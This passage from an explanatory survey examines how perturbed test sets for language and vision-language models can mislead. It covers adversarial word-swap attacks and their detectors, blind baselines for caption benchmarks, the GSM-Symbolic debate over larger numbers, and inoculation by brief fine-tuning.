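Traces that affect scores can raise or lower them. Unfamiliar wording can make a perturbed set too hard, while a trace that appears mostly with one answer can make the set too easy, because a model can pick that answer without doing the task.

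### Confidence and distance from the training data

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *DA3*, looked for traces in the way the target model responds to a text. One measure is the model's confidence, the highest probability that it gives to any label:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

With two labels, confidence can't fall below 50%. The other measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how far a text lies from the training texts in the model's numerical representation:

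$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)^{\top}}$$

Here $h$ is the representation of the text, $\mu$ is the average representation of the training texts, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how they vary. The distance is roughly the number of standard deviations between the text and the average. Suppose the training texts have a standard deviation of 1 along one dimension and 5 along another, unrelated one. A text 5 units from the average has a distance of 5 if it differs only along the first dimension, but 1 if it differs only along the second.

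BERT's confidence was above 90% for most original texts in SST-2 and in MRPC, which asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing. Its confidence was below 60% for most of the MRPC texts that BERT-Attack had edited.

This shift is probably largely because attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, which tends to leave the text just past the point where the model switches labels. The model's confidence is low there even if the wording is ordinary. For example, after Alzantot and colleagues attacked a review about "terrible acting", the model gave it the wrong label with 59.8% confidence.

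Wang, Dong and colleagues also tested how many successful edits a simple alarm would catch. It flags a text if the model's confidence is unusually low, or the distance unusually large, compared with the training data. Their success rates with and without the alarm imply these shares for attacks on BERT:

| Successful edits flagged (%) | TextFooler, by confidence | BERT-Attack, by confidence | TextFooler, by distance | BERT-Attack, by distance |
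|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44 | 42 | 3 | 6 |
| MRPC | 40 | 38 | 5 | 31 |
| RTE | 30 | 29 | 19 | 24 |
| CoLA | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Most successful edits therefore evade both checks. The low figures for CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, may partly reflect wrong labels. One edit changed "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine" but kept the label "acceptable". BERT classified the edited sentence as "unacceptable", which counted as an error.

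The distance trace also depends on the target model. A2T, another synonym attack, changed no more words than TextFooler. Even so, distance flagged 35% to 71% of A2T's successful edits against BERT, but at most 7% of those against RoBERTa.

To test whether an attack could avoid these traces, Wang, Dong and colleagues built one, also called DA3, that trains a language model to propose less detectable substitutes. On SST-2, adding the training term for confidence cut the share of successful edits that the confidence alarm caught from 52% to 30%. The attack's success rate also fell, from 98% to 77%, but BERT still classified only 21% of the edited texts correctly. BERT therefore makes many errors even on texts without this trace. Wrong labels probably explain few of these errors, since human judges chose the recorded label almost as often for edited texts (68% of a sample of 50) as for the originals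 (74%).

The same edits can fool a model while leaving little trace in its confidence. On SST-2, TextFooler's edits lowered the accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, from 89.9% to 69.0%, and the confidence alarm detected only about 4% of the edits that fooled the model. On MRPC, it detected about a third.

### Detectors that compare representations

Yoo and colleagues built a detector that needs no perturbed texts for training. It takes the target model's representations of the training texts, removes uninformative dimensions and outliers, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the remaining data for each label. It flags new texts that are improbable under that distribution. The detector separated perturbed texts from originals better than the competing methods, including detection by word frequency, in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

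Detection tests usually compare originals with successful attacks only, so a detector might be picking up the model's mistakes rather than the edits to the text. Including edits that failed to fool the model would help separate these explanations, and Yoo and colleagues suggest this as a harder and more realistic test.

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, compared each text with its nearest neighbours. One of their detectors estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is higher when a text has no especially close neighbours:

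$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance from the text to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $k$ is the number of neighbours. With three neighbours, the estimate is 1.4 if they are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 if they are at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. The detector calculates this estimate for each of BERT's 12 layers and trains a simple classifier on the 12 numbers.

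The other detector, MDRE, uses the distance to the nearest training text with the same predicted label, measured in four language models. The table gives both detectors' accuracy on equal numbers of originals and successful attacks on BERT, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Type of edit | IMDb, LID (%) | IMDb, MDRE (%) | MultiNLI, LID (%) | MultiNLI, MDRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 91 | 92 | 73 | 70 |
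| Word swaps | 84 | 76 | 58 | 63 |
| Rephrasing | 91 | 95 | 61 | 68 |

Detection is harder on MultiNLI, where the test texts come from different genres than the training texts, so even the original test texts are some distance from the training texts. MDRE may also benefit from BERT's errors. If BERT mistakes a positive review for a negative one, MDRE compares it with negative reviews, which would probably be further from it than positive reviews even if nobody had edited it.

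A detector based on the probability a language model assigns to a text did no better than chance, at 47% to 50%. This score multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so it depends heavily on the text's length. The result therefore doesn't show that the edited texts read as naturally as the originals, and comparing each text with its own original might still reveal a difference.

The word-swapped IMDb reviews also show that a perturbed text can keep its trace but mislead other models much less often. The set included only reviews that the attacked copy of BERT got wrong. A second copy, trained on the same data with a different random seed, got 70% of them right, and RoBERTa got 87% right. All three models received the same words, so whatever was unusual about them was not enough to cause most of the original errors.

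### Attacks that have to look natural

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, argue that most of the texts that fool such models are unnatural and unlikely to occur in practice. They tested this with an anomaly detector, a version of BERT that they trained in two stages:

1. Train it to tell originals from texts with the same kind of edits as an attack makes, whether or not the edits fool the target model.
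2. Train it further on successful attacks and their originals.

On MR, a set of short movie reviews, the detector caught 80% of the texts edited by TextFooler and 73% of those edited by BERT-Attack, while wrongly flagging about 4% of the originals. Wang, Bao and colleagues then reran the attacks, this time requiring each edited text to get past the detector.

| Attack success against BERT (%) | MR, no detector | MR, detector | MultiNLI, no detector | MultiNLI, detector |
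|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typing errors) | 82.2 | 8.5 | 76.8 | 25.2 |
| TextFooler | 80.5 | 35.2 | 86.5 | 38.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.7 | 13.9 | 89.8 | 15.2 |

They conclude that these models are more robust than earlier work had claimed. The large fall does not directly measure naturalness, because the detector was trained on the attacks' own edits and may flag patterns typical of an attack even in a sentence that would seem fine to a reader. Part of the fall may also come from having fewer edits to choose from, as with the swaps that had to match the original words' frequency.

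An attack can partly evade the detector, as TextFooler did on MR. The detector caught 80% of TextFooler's edits there. Discarding those edits would have left a success rate of about 16%, but TextFooler reached 35% by finding others.

The detector also flags synonym swaps made at random rather than to fool a classifier. Wang, Bao and colleagues used it to select sentences with such swaps as extra training data for BERT. Accuracy on the unedited MR test set rose from 86.4% to 87.1% with ordinary random swaps and to 88.3% with swaps that the detector had flagged. Evidently, an edit can be detectable and still leave the sentence's label usable for training.

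### Captions that give away the answer

A sentiment benchmark contains both positive and negative edited reviews, so signs of editing reveal little about the label. In many tests of vision-language models, by contrast, signs of editing reveal the answer. The model must pick the right caption for an image from several. People wrote the right caption, and a program made the wrong ones by replacing, swapping or shuffling its words.

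Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, found that many of the wrong captions were nonsensical or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Olives and grape inside a plate". The researchers gave the captions from three benchmarks to two "blind" models that never saw the images. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. They compared these two models with 17 versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image.

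Vera alone beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks. The table shows six of the tasks, including the one where it did not. The number of captions to choose from differs between benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark and task | Vera, no image (%) | Best CLIP model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order | 59.8 | 44.9 |
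| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 | 77.0 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 | 87.9 |

Hsieh and colleagues then built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, from the COCO collection of captioned photographs:

1. ChatGPT writes each wrong caption, with instructions to keep it grammatical and plausible. For "Two adult bears play fight in the water", a rule had changed "water" to "soda". ChatGPT's version has a flock of ducks play fighting in the water.
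2. People remove captions that still fit the image. If "child" becomes "girl", for example, the caption may remain true.
3. An algorithm balances the plausibility and grammar scores.

The balancing step calculates a score gap for each pair of captions:

$$g = M(\text{right caption}) - M(\text{wrong caption})$$

where $M$ is the score from one of the blind models. With two blind models, each pair has two gaps, which place it in a cell on a grid. The algorithm matches every cell with the one where both gaps have the opposite sign, and keeps equal numbers of pairs from the two. If 30 pairs favour the right caption by a certain amount and 10 favour the wrong one by the same amount, it keeps 10 of each. Both blind models then score about 50% on the 7,512 pairs that remain, which is chance. The method guarantees this result, so it can't show that other traces are gone.

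Earlier progress looked different when measured with the new captions. NegCLIP is a method that trains CLIP to reject wrong captions. Hsieh and colleagues tested it on SugarCrepe and on captions they made from COCO with the old rules, with two captions to choose from each time.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP trained on COCO | NegCLIP | Gain | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words, old rules | 77.1 | 94.5 | 17.5 | 95.3 |
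| Replaced words, SugarCrepe | 84.8 | 88.3 | 3.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped words, old rules | 68.8 | 94.5 | 25.7 | 100 |
| Swapped words, SugarCrepe | 70.8 | 76.2 | 5.4 | 99.5 |

For each row, NegCLIP was trained on the same type of wrong caption, made with the old rules. It nearly matched human performance on replaced words under those rules but closed only a quarter of the gap on SugarCrepe, so the smaller gain there isn't just due to less room for improvement.

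Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to spot artefacts. In support of this, they also found that training on captions with replaced words raised accuracy on shuffled captions from 63.0% to 88.2%. Replacing a word teaches a model little about word order, but captions altered in either way often make no sense.

### Traces that survived the rebuild

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues found in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) that other blind models could still do well on SugarCrepe. The best, a captioning model they had trained partly on COCO and tested without images, averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model.

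Length was one remaining trace in SugarCrepe, where some wrong captions add an object and are therefore longer. Every extra word lowers a caption's total probability, so choosing the caption that was more probable under Llama 2 gave the right answer on 92% of these items. This fell to 16% when Udandarao and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length.

The balancing also worked only for the models that Hsieh and colleagues had used. The grammar checker scored 52.7% on average, but two models from the same family, trained for other tasks, scored 67.8% and 68.5%. Udandarao and colleagues say the problem arose because people wrote the correct captions and a language model wrote the incorrect ones. They recommend taking both kinds from the same source.

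Still, SugarCrepe measures some use of the image. When the wrong caption replaces one object with another, CLIP is right on 90.9% of items, and the best blind model, which is given only the captions, is right on 71.6%.

They also recommend testing images and captions in matched sets. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) does this with pairs of generated images that differ in one detail, such as whether a tin is red or blue. Each image has its own caption, and a model passes only if it picks the right caption for both. A model given only the captions prefers the same one both times, so it always fails. In earlier benchmarks with two images, an average of 97% of the pixels changed, so a model could often match captions by the general scene. The average in *CompoSET* is 8%.

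All 22 models that Delisle and Perona tested scored at or below chance, although they had done well on earlier benchmarks. Random guessing passes 25% of the time, but a model that is barely sensitive to the changed detail can score lower, because it will usually rate the same caption higher for both images and fail. The models were all of CLIP's type, which encodes images and texts separately, so the result doesn't extend to the leading chatbots of 2026.

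Ready-made text-only models can miss patterns specific to one test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and test it on the rest, rotating the held-out fifth until the model has answered every question. On VSI-Bench, a set of template questions about videos of rooms, this training raised the model's score without video from 24.7% to 42.7%. One pattern in VSI-Bench is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

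The same training didn't help on MMMU, a benchmark of specialist knowledge, where the score fell from 34.2% to 33.6%. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so it must have relied mainly on what it already knew. Brown and colleagues can therefore separate the effect of patterns in a benchmark from that of a model's prior knowledge, whereas an ordinary blind test measures both together.

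### Whether a model uses the trace

A high score from a model given only part of the input shows that a shortcut exists, but a model given the full input may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. A version of RoBERTa given only one of the two sentences got 70% of the labels right, and a version given both got 91%.

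They then selected items that a simple model could solve, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words without regard to sentence structure. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise to change the label, without changing the hypothesis. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and on an ox in the Sahara in the new one, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer for both versions and get the new one wrong.

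RoBERTa got 73% of the edited items right on average, so it was using the premise. But its accuracy ranged from 90% when a contradiction became an entailment to 42% when a neutral pair became one, so the hypothesis may still have misled it in some cases. Srikanth and Rudinger call blind baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be ignoring part of its input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and finds that some models still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and dataset.

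## Whether the difference explains the drop in accuracy

A perturbed set can contain a trace that no model uses. Similarly, when a perturbed set has rarer words or larger numbers than its original and scores fall, the difference may not have caused the drop. The most carefully argued example is GSM-Symbolic, the set of maths problems made from GSM8K.

### Fifty versions of each problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 problems. They read ten versions per template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved, so wrong labels are probably rare.

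Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 22 of 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggested that some originals had leaked into the training data, and also hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from that data.

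When only the names were changed, the models' average accuracy on the variants was close to their accuracy on the originals. Most of the drop therefore comes from the new numbers. This could be because the models memorised the original problems with their numbers, or because the new numbers are harder to calculate with.

### Larger numbers in the variants

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, points out that one published template cannot produce its own original problem. The original has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, with 62 toys in total, so the answer is 14. But the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200.

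One variant of this problem has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238. It takes the same steps as the original but needs three-digit arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues quote the answer from an early version of Mistral 7B Instruct, which added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 to get −80 and concluded that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic mistake, but subtracting in the wrong order looks more like a failure of reasoning.

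Ivanova and colleagues measured how two models' accuracy on plain additions falls as the numbers get longer, then estimated how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, and others may stay closer to their originals.

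Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in all the problem texts, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{original}}(x) - F_{\text{variant}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of integers that are no larger than $x$. They found a $D$ of 0.12, so at some value of $x$ the two shares differ by 12 percentage points. For instance, 70% of the integers in the originals might be no larger than some value, compared with 58% in the variants. The p-value was below 0.001, but it is less useful than $D$ because the test assumes independent numbers, and the 50 versions of a template draw theirs from the same ranges.

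Długosz and colleagues see this as contradicting a statement by Mirzadeh and colleagues that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly". But that statement is about the number of digits in the final answers, not the numbers in the questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid versions, and that more of the variants have three-digit answers. The two groups mainly disagree about whether these changes matter.

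They argue that it doesn't, because the models calculate well with numbers of this size. In the solutions written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But small differences add up over several steps. If a solution takes four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, the share of solutions without an error is $0.989^4 \approx 95.7\%$ on GSM8K and $0.983^4 \approx 93.4\%$ on GSM-Symbolic. That would account for 2.3 of the 7.9 points this model lost.

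### A regression with a baseline for each problem

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models and used a regression to separate the effect of number size from that of being a variant. An ordinary comparison would treat all the answers as independent, but a hard problem tends to be hard in all its versions. They therefore used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each problem its own baseline:

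$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model solves version $j$ of problem $i$. $V_{ij}$ is 0 for the original and 1 for a variant, $\beta_0$ is the overall baseline, and $u_i$ raises or lowers that baseline for problem $i$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so $e^{\beta_1}$ is an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a variant as for its original. If the model solves the original 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), it would solve the variant 67% of the time (2 to 1).

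A second regression adds number size:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + \beta_2 \gamma_{ij} + u_i, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

The sum covers every integer written in digits in the problem text. For the toy problem, $\gamma$ is 5.1 in the original and 7.4 in the variant with 238 toys. In the regression for Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of $\gamma$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.74, so this increase roughly halves them. If the model had a 90% chance of solving the original, number size alone would lower its chance on the variant to about 82%.

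If larger numbers caused the whole drop, adding $\gamma$ should bring the odds ratio for variants close to 1. To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues resampled the 100 problems 2,000 times and refitted the regressions each time.

Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. The change was significant at the usual 5% level for only eight models:

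| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with number size added | p-value with number size added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
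| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

After adding number size, the drop in accuracy is no longer significant for four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. This doesn't mean that number size explains their whole drop. Measured in log odds, the drop shrinks by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral 7B Instruct. It shrinks by only about a fifth for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct, which lose significance because they were already close to the threshold. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, it doesn't shrink at all.

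The regression may underestimate the role of arithmetic, because $\gamma$ ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation. Długosz and colleagues also tested this more directly by having the model write a short Python program and the computer do the calculation. Phi-2 then solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its drop of 20 points disappeared. Phi-2 could evidently set up the variants about as well as the originals. Number size also no longer significantly predicted errors for any of the eight models.

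Arithmetic may still not explain all of Phi-2's drop, because the model often gave no answer with the standard prompt. A new prompt can also change more than the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B still did its own calculations, but its gap shrank from 7.9 points to 0.8 when the worked examples in the prompt had headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. Długosz and colleagues attribute the original gap for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral to patterns learned in training, but say they cannot rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

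### How much a non-significant result says

If no model had a real drop, 20 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one false positive on average. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remains significant. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points with a p-value of 0.026, and its instruction-tuned version lost 7.1 points with a p-value of 0.078. These results are too similar to suggest that only the first model is fragile.

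The uncertainty is large because there are only 100 original problems. For Phi-3-medium, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, so the odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from 87% lower to 56% higher on the variants. Adding more original problems would reduce the uncertainty much more than generating more variants of the same ones.

The direction of the changes is also some evidence of a decline. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the chance of at least 19 out of 20 going down would be about 1 in 50,000. But the models are not independent, because they all answered the same originals and many are versions of one another. Ivanova and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing seven models from different families and testing whether scores fell overall. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each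 family and 0.078 with the smallest. A modest average decline therefore seems likely, but the evidence is weak.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested each model separately, using the published scores, and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three models did worse on the variants, and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. The results for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B are doubtful because the published table gives each model exactly the same score and standard deviation on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error. In the rerun, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

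Mirzadeh and colleagues, in a reply added to their paper, accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in names, so any inconsistency is evidence against understanding. Gemma 2 9B solved some renamed versions of a problem and failed others. Larger numbers can't explain this, because only the names changed. But a model's results can vary across versions without its accuracy being lower on new ones.

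The rerun used only open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, none of them recent. It left out OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models because they were too expensive or technically awkward to include. In the original results, accuracy fell by 3.3 points for o1-preview and 0.1 for GPT-4o, and rose by 1.5 for o1-mini, so even in 2024 the drop was small or absent in the strongest models.

### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

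The largest drops in the 2024 paper are on GSM-NoOp, a related set that adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, compared with 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic.

The most likely rival explanation here is a faulty label. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a March 2026 test of this explanation. Apple, where most of the paper's authors worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. GPT-5.5 judged the clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 usable results. In one rejected clause, the same bags had held 8 kg each last season, which a reader could take as the weight to use.

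On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. On the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was significant. A set of 117 problems is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but a drop of 30 points would be obvious.

The filter may have made the test easier as well as fairer, because clauses that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, often disagreed with GPT-5.5 and kept 36% of the problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops in accuracy on the problems it kept were not significant either. Human judges would provide a more independent check.

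Ambiguity may not explain all of the drop in the smaller 2024 models either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored such a clause. This should have made the intended reading clear, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

### Training briefly on the perturbed items

Inoculation by fine-tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, looks for the cause of a drop by changing the model's training. It works like this:

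1. Train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original and perturbed test sets.
2. Continue training on a small number of perturbed items, and stop when accuracy on the original development set no longer improves.
3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

If the gap closes and the original score holds, the original training data probably lacked something that the model could easily learn. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for instance because their labels are balanced differently or one contains a shortcut that the other lacks.

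Liu and colleagues applied this to five of the NLI stress tests by Naik and colleagues and to Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension set that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. The table gives results for two older neural networks, ESIM on the NLI sets and BiDAF on Adversarial SQuAD.

| Perturbed set | Gap after brief training | Score on original set |
|---|---|---|
| Added "and true is true" | Over 90% closed with 100 items | Stays high |
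| Added clause with "not" | Over 90% closed with 100 items | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Much longer premises | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Closed with 100 items | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Over 60% closed with 400 items | Falls by 7% |

The result for the two added clauses supports the earlier evidence that unfamiliar text, rather than negation, caused most of that drop. ESIM cannot have learned much about meaning from 100 items, but it could learn to ignore a clause that appears in all of them. The result for longer premises is weak evidence, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points there. Spelling errors seem to expose a weakness that is harder to fix, since a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input did not close that gap either.

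The numerical set shows that a closed gap can be misleading. It seems unlikely that 100 items could teach ESIM algebra, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. In 35% of the items, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items are labelled "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind correctly label more than 80% of the set. A model that learns such rules will do better on the numerical set and may do worse on ordinary pairs, where the rules don't hold.

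A very uneven label balance has the same effect, because the model can learn the most common label. Liu and colleagues therefore consider the method uninformative for sets like the antonym test, where every answer is "contradiction". Wrong labels that follow no pattern can mislead in the other direction, because brief training cannot teach the model to match them and the remaining gap would look like a weakness in the model.

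### Whether the model learns the skill or the dataset

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, object that a model can improve on one perturbed set and still fail another that targets the same skill, for example because the second set has more complex sentences. The model would then have learned quirks of the first set. They propose deliberately varying such properties between the training and test items, as well as the particular sentences.

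Adversarial SQuAD is a good test of this objection because its misleading sentence always comes at the end of the passage, so a model could learn to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, shuffled the sentences in each passage to remove this clue. They compared training a small version of ELECTRA on 700 randomly chosen items with training it on the 500 items where the quality of its answers had varied most during an earlier round of training.

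| Exactly correct answers (%) | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 78.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| 700 random items | 76.4 | 74.6 | 67.0 |
| 500 most variable items | 75.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 |

Training on random items raised ELECTRA's score by 11.0 points on Adversarial SQuAD but by only 5.4 on the shuffled version, so about half of the gain seems to depend on the position of the misleading sentence. Training on more random items eventually lowered its score on the shuffled version, which also suggests that the model was learning the position.

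Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that their selected items avoid this problem because the shuffled score kept rising as they added more of them. But the gains were 13.3 and 6.6 points, so again only half carried over. They also appear to have tested on the full set, including the training items. If so, memorization of those items could have inflated both gains.

Fine-tuning on perturbed items can also fail to bring lasting benefits. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa on statements about tables of facts, such as the details of a music album. They changed the statements or the tables and found that the model often ignored the relevant rows. Fine-tuning on perturbed items did not solve this problem and lowered the model's overall performance.

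Inoculation is therefore better for ruling out explanations than for identifying the right one. If fine-tuning on 100 synonym-swapped reviews restored a model's accuracy on thousands of others, missing vocabulary could not be the main cause of the drop, since 100 reviews contain only a fraction of the rare words. The model might have learned to give less weight to unfamiliar words, or it might have picked up a bias in the labels. Distinguishing between these would require another test set without that bias.

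### When the difference is part of the attack

Whether a difference between two datasets is a defect depends on the claim that the drop in accuracy is meant to support. Some researchers test whether an attacker can make a system fail. The relevant quantity is then the share of texts for which at least one permitted edit causes an error:

$$\text{Success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') \neq y(x')\right]$$

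Here $A(x_i)$ contains the edits that the attacker can make to text $i$, $f$ is the model, and $y(x')$ is the true label of the edited text. The bracketed term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum, a text counts as an error if any one of the allowed edits causes an error.

An attacker has no reason to keep the original word frequencies. If replacing a common word with a rare one gets a false rumour past a misinformation filter, the filter has failed, even if the rare word is unrepresentative. Matching the word frequencies of the original and perturbed datasets would exclude this kind of attack from the test and make the filter look safer than it is.

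The labels still have to be right, because the formula uses the true label, and the count must include the texts on which the attack failed. A security claim applies only to attackers who can query the model as freely as the attack did, since edits that fool one model often fail on another. Rare words can help a defender detect attacks, as in the frequency-based detector, even when they are not a flaw in the test.

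### When the difference is a rival explanation

Other researchers use a drop in accuracy as evidence that a model doesn't understand meaning. That inference requires comparing texts that are equally difficult in other respects. If a classifier fails on reviews edited to include rare synonyms, it may be unable to recognise the same opinion in different words, or it may not have learned those words. A fair comparison would include unedited reviews with equally rare words. If the classifier fails on those as often, the drop is evidence of a limited vocabulary more than of a failure to handle paraphrase.

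People can disagree about which abilities count as understanding. For maths word problems, Ivanova and colleagues count turning the story into calculations as reasoning, but not carrying them out. Długosz and colleagues also exclude arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that people rarely make mistakes in such simple sums, especially with scratch paper. A drop caused by larger numbers is a real failure if the claim is that a model can reliably solve school problems, since that skill includes arithmetic. To support the claim that the model cannot reason, though, arithmetic has to be separated out.

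The same distinction applies to words. A sentiment classifier needs to handle "horrific", but failing on "odoriferous" matters much less because reviewers hardly ever use it.

However reasoning is defined, a drop in accuracy shows that a model memorised the original problems in training only if the new problems are as easy as the originals for a model that has seen neither. A model that had never seen GSM8K could also do worse on variants with larger numbers.

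## How perturbed test sets can control for these differences

Researchers can control a difference most easily before anyone makes the edit. Afterward, they can measure how much each edit changed, check the labels, rebalance the remaining items and, in the analysis, separate the causes of errors.

### Restricting the edits

A rule can exclude edits that are likely to cause trouble. Mozes and colleagues, for example, allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words. *perturber* builds similar limits into some of its edits. Its synonym edit picks WordNet synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence, which should avoid many swaps like "urge" for "recommend". Another edit deletes very common words such as "the", but keeps negations, question words and logical words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies 15 kinds of edit to existing benchmarks and doesn't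 let typing errors alter equations.

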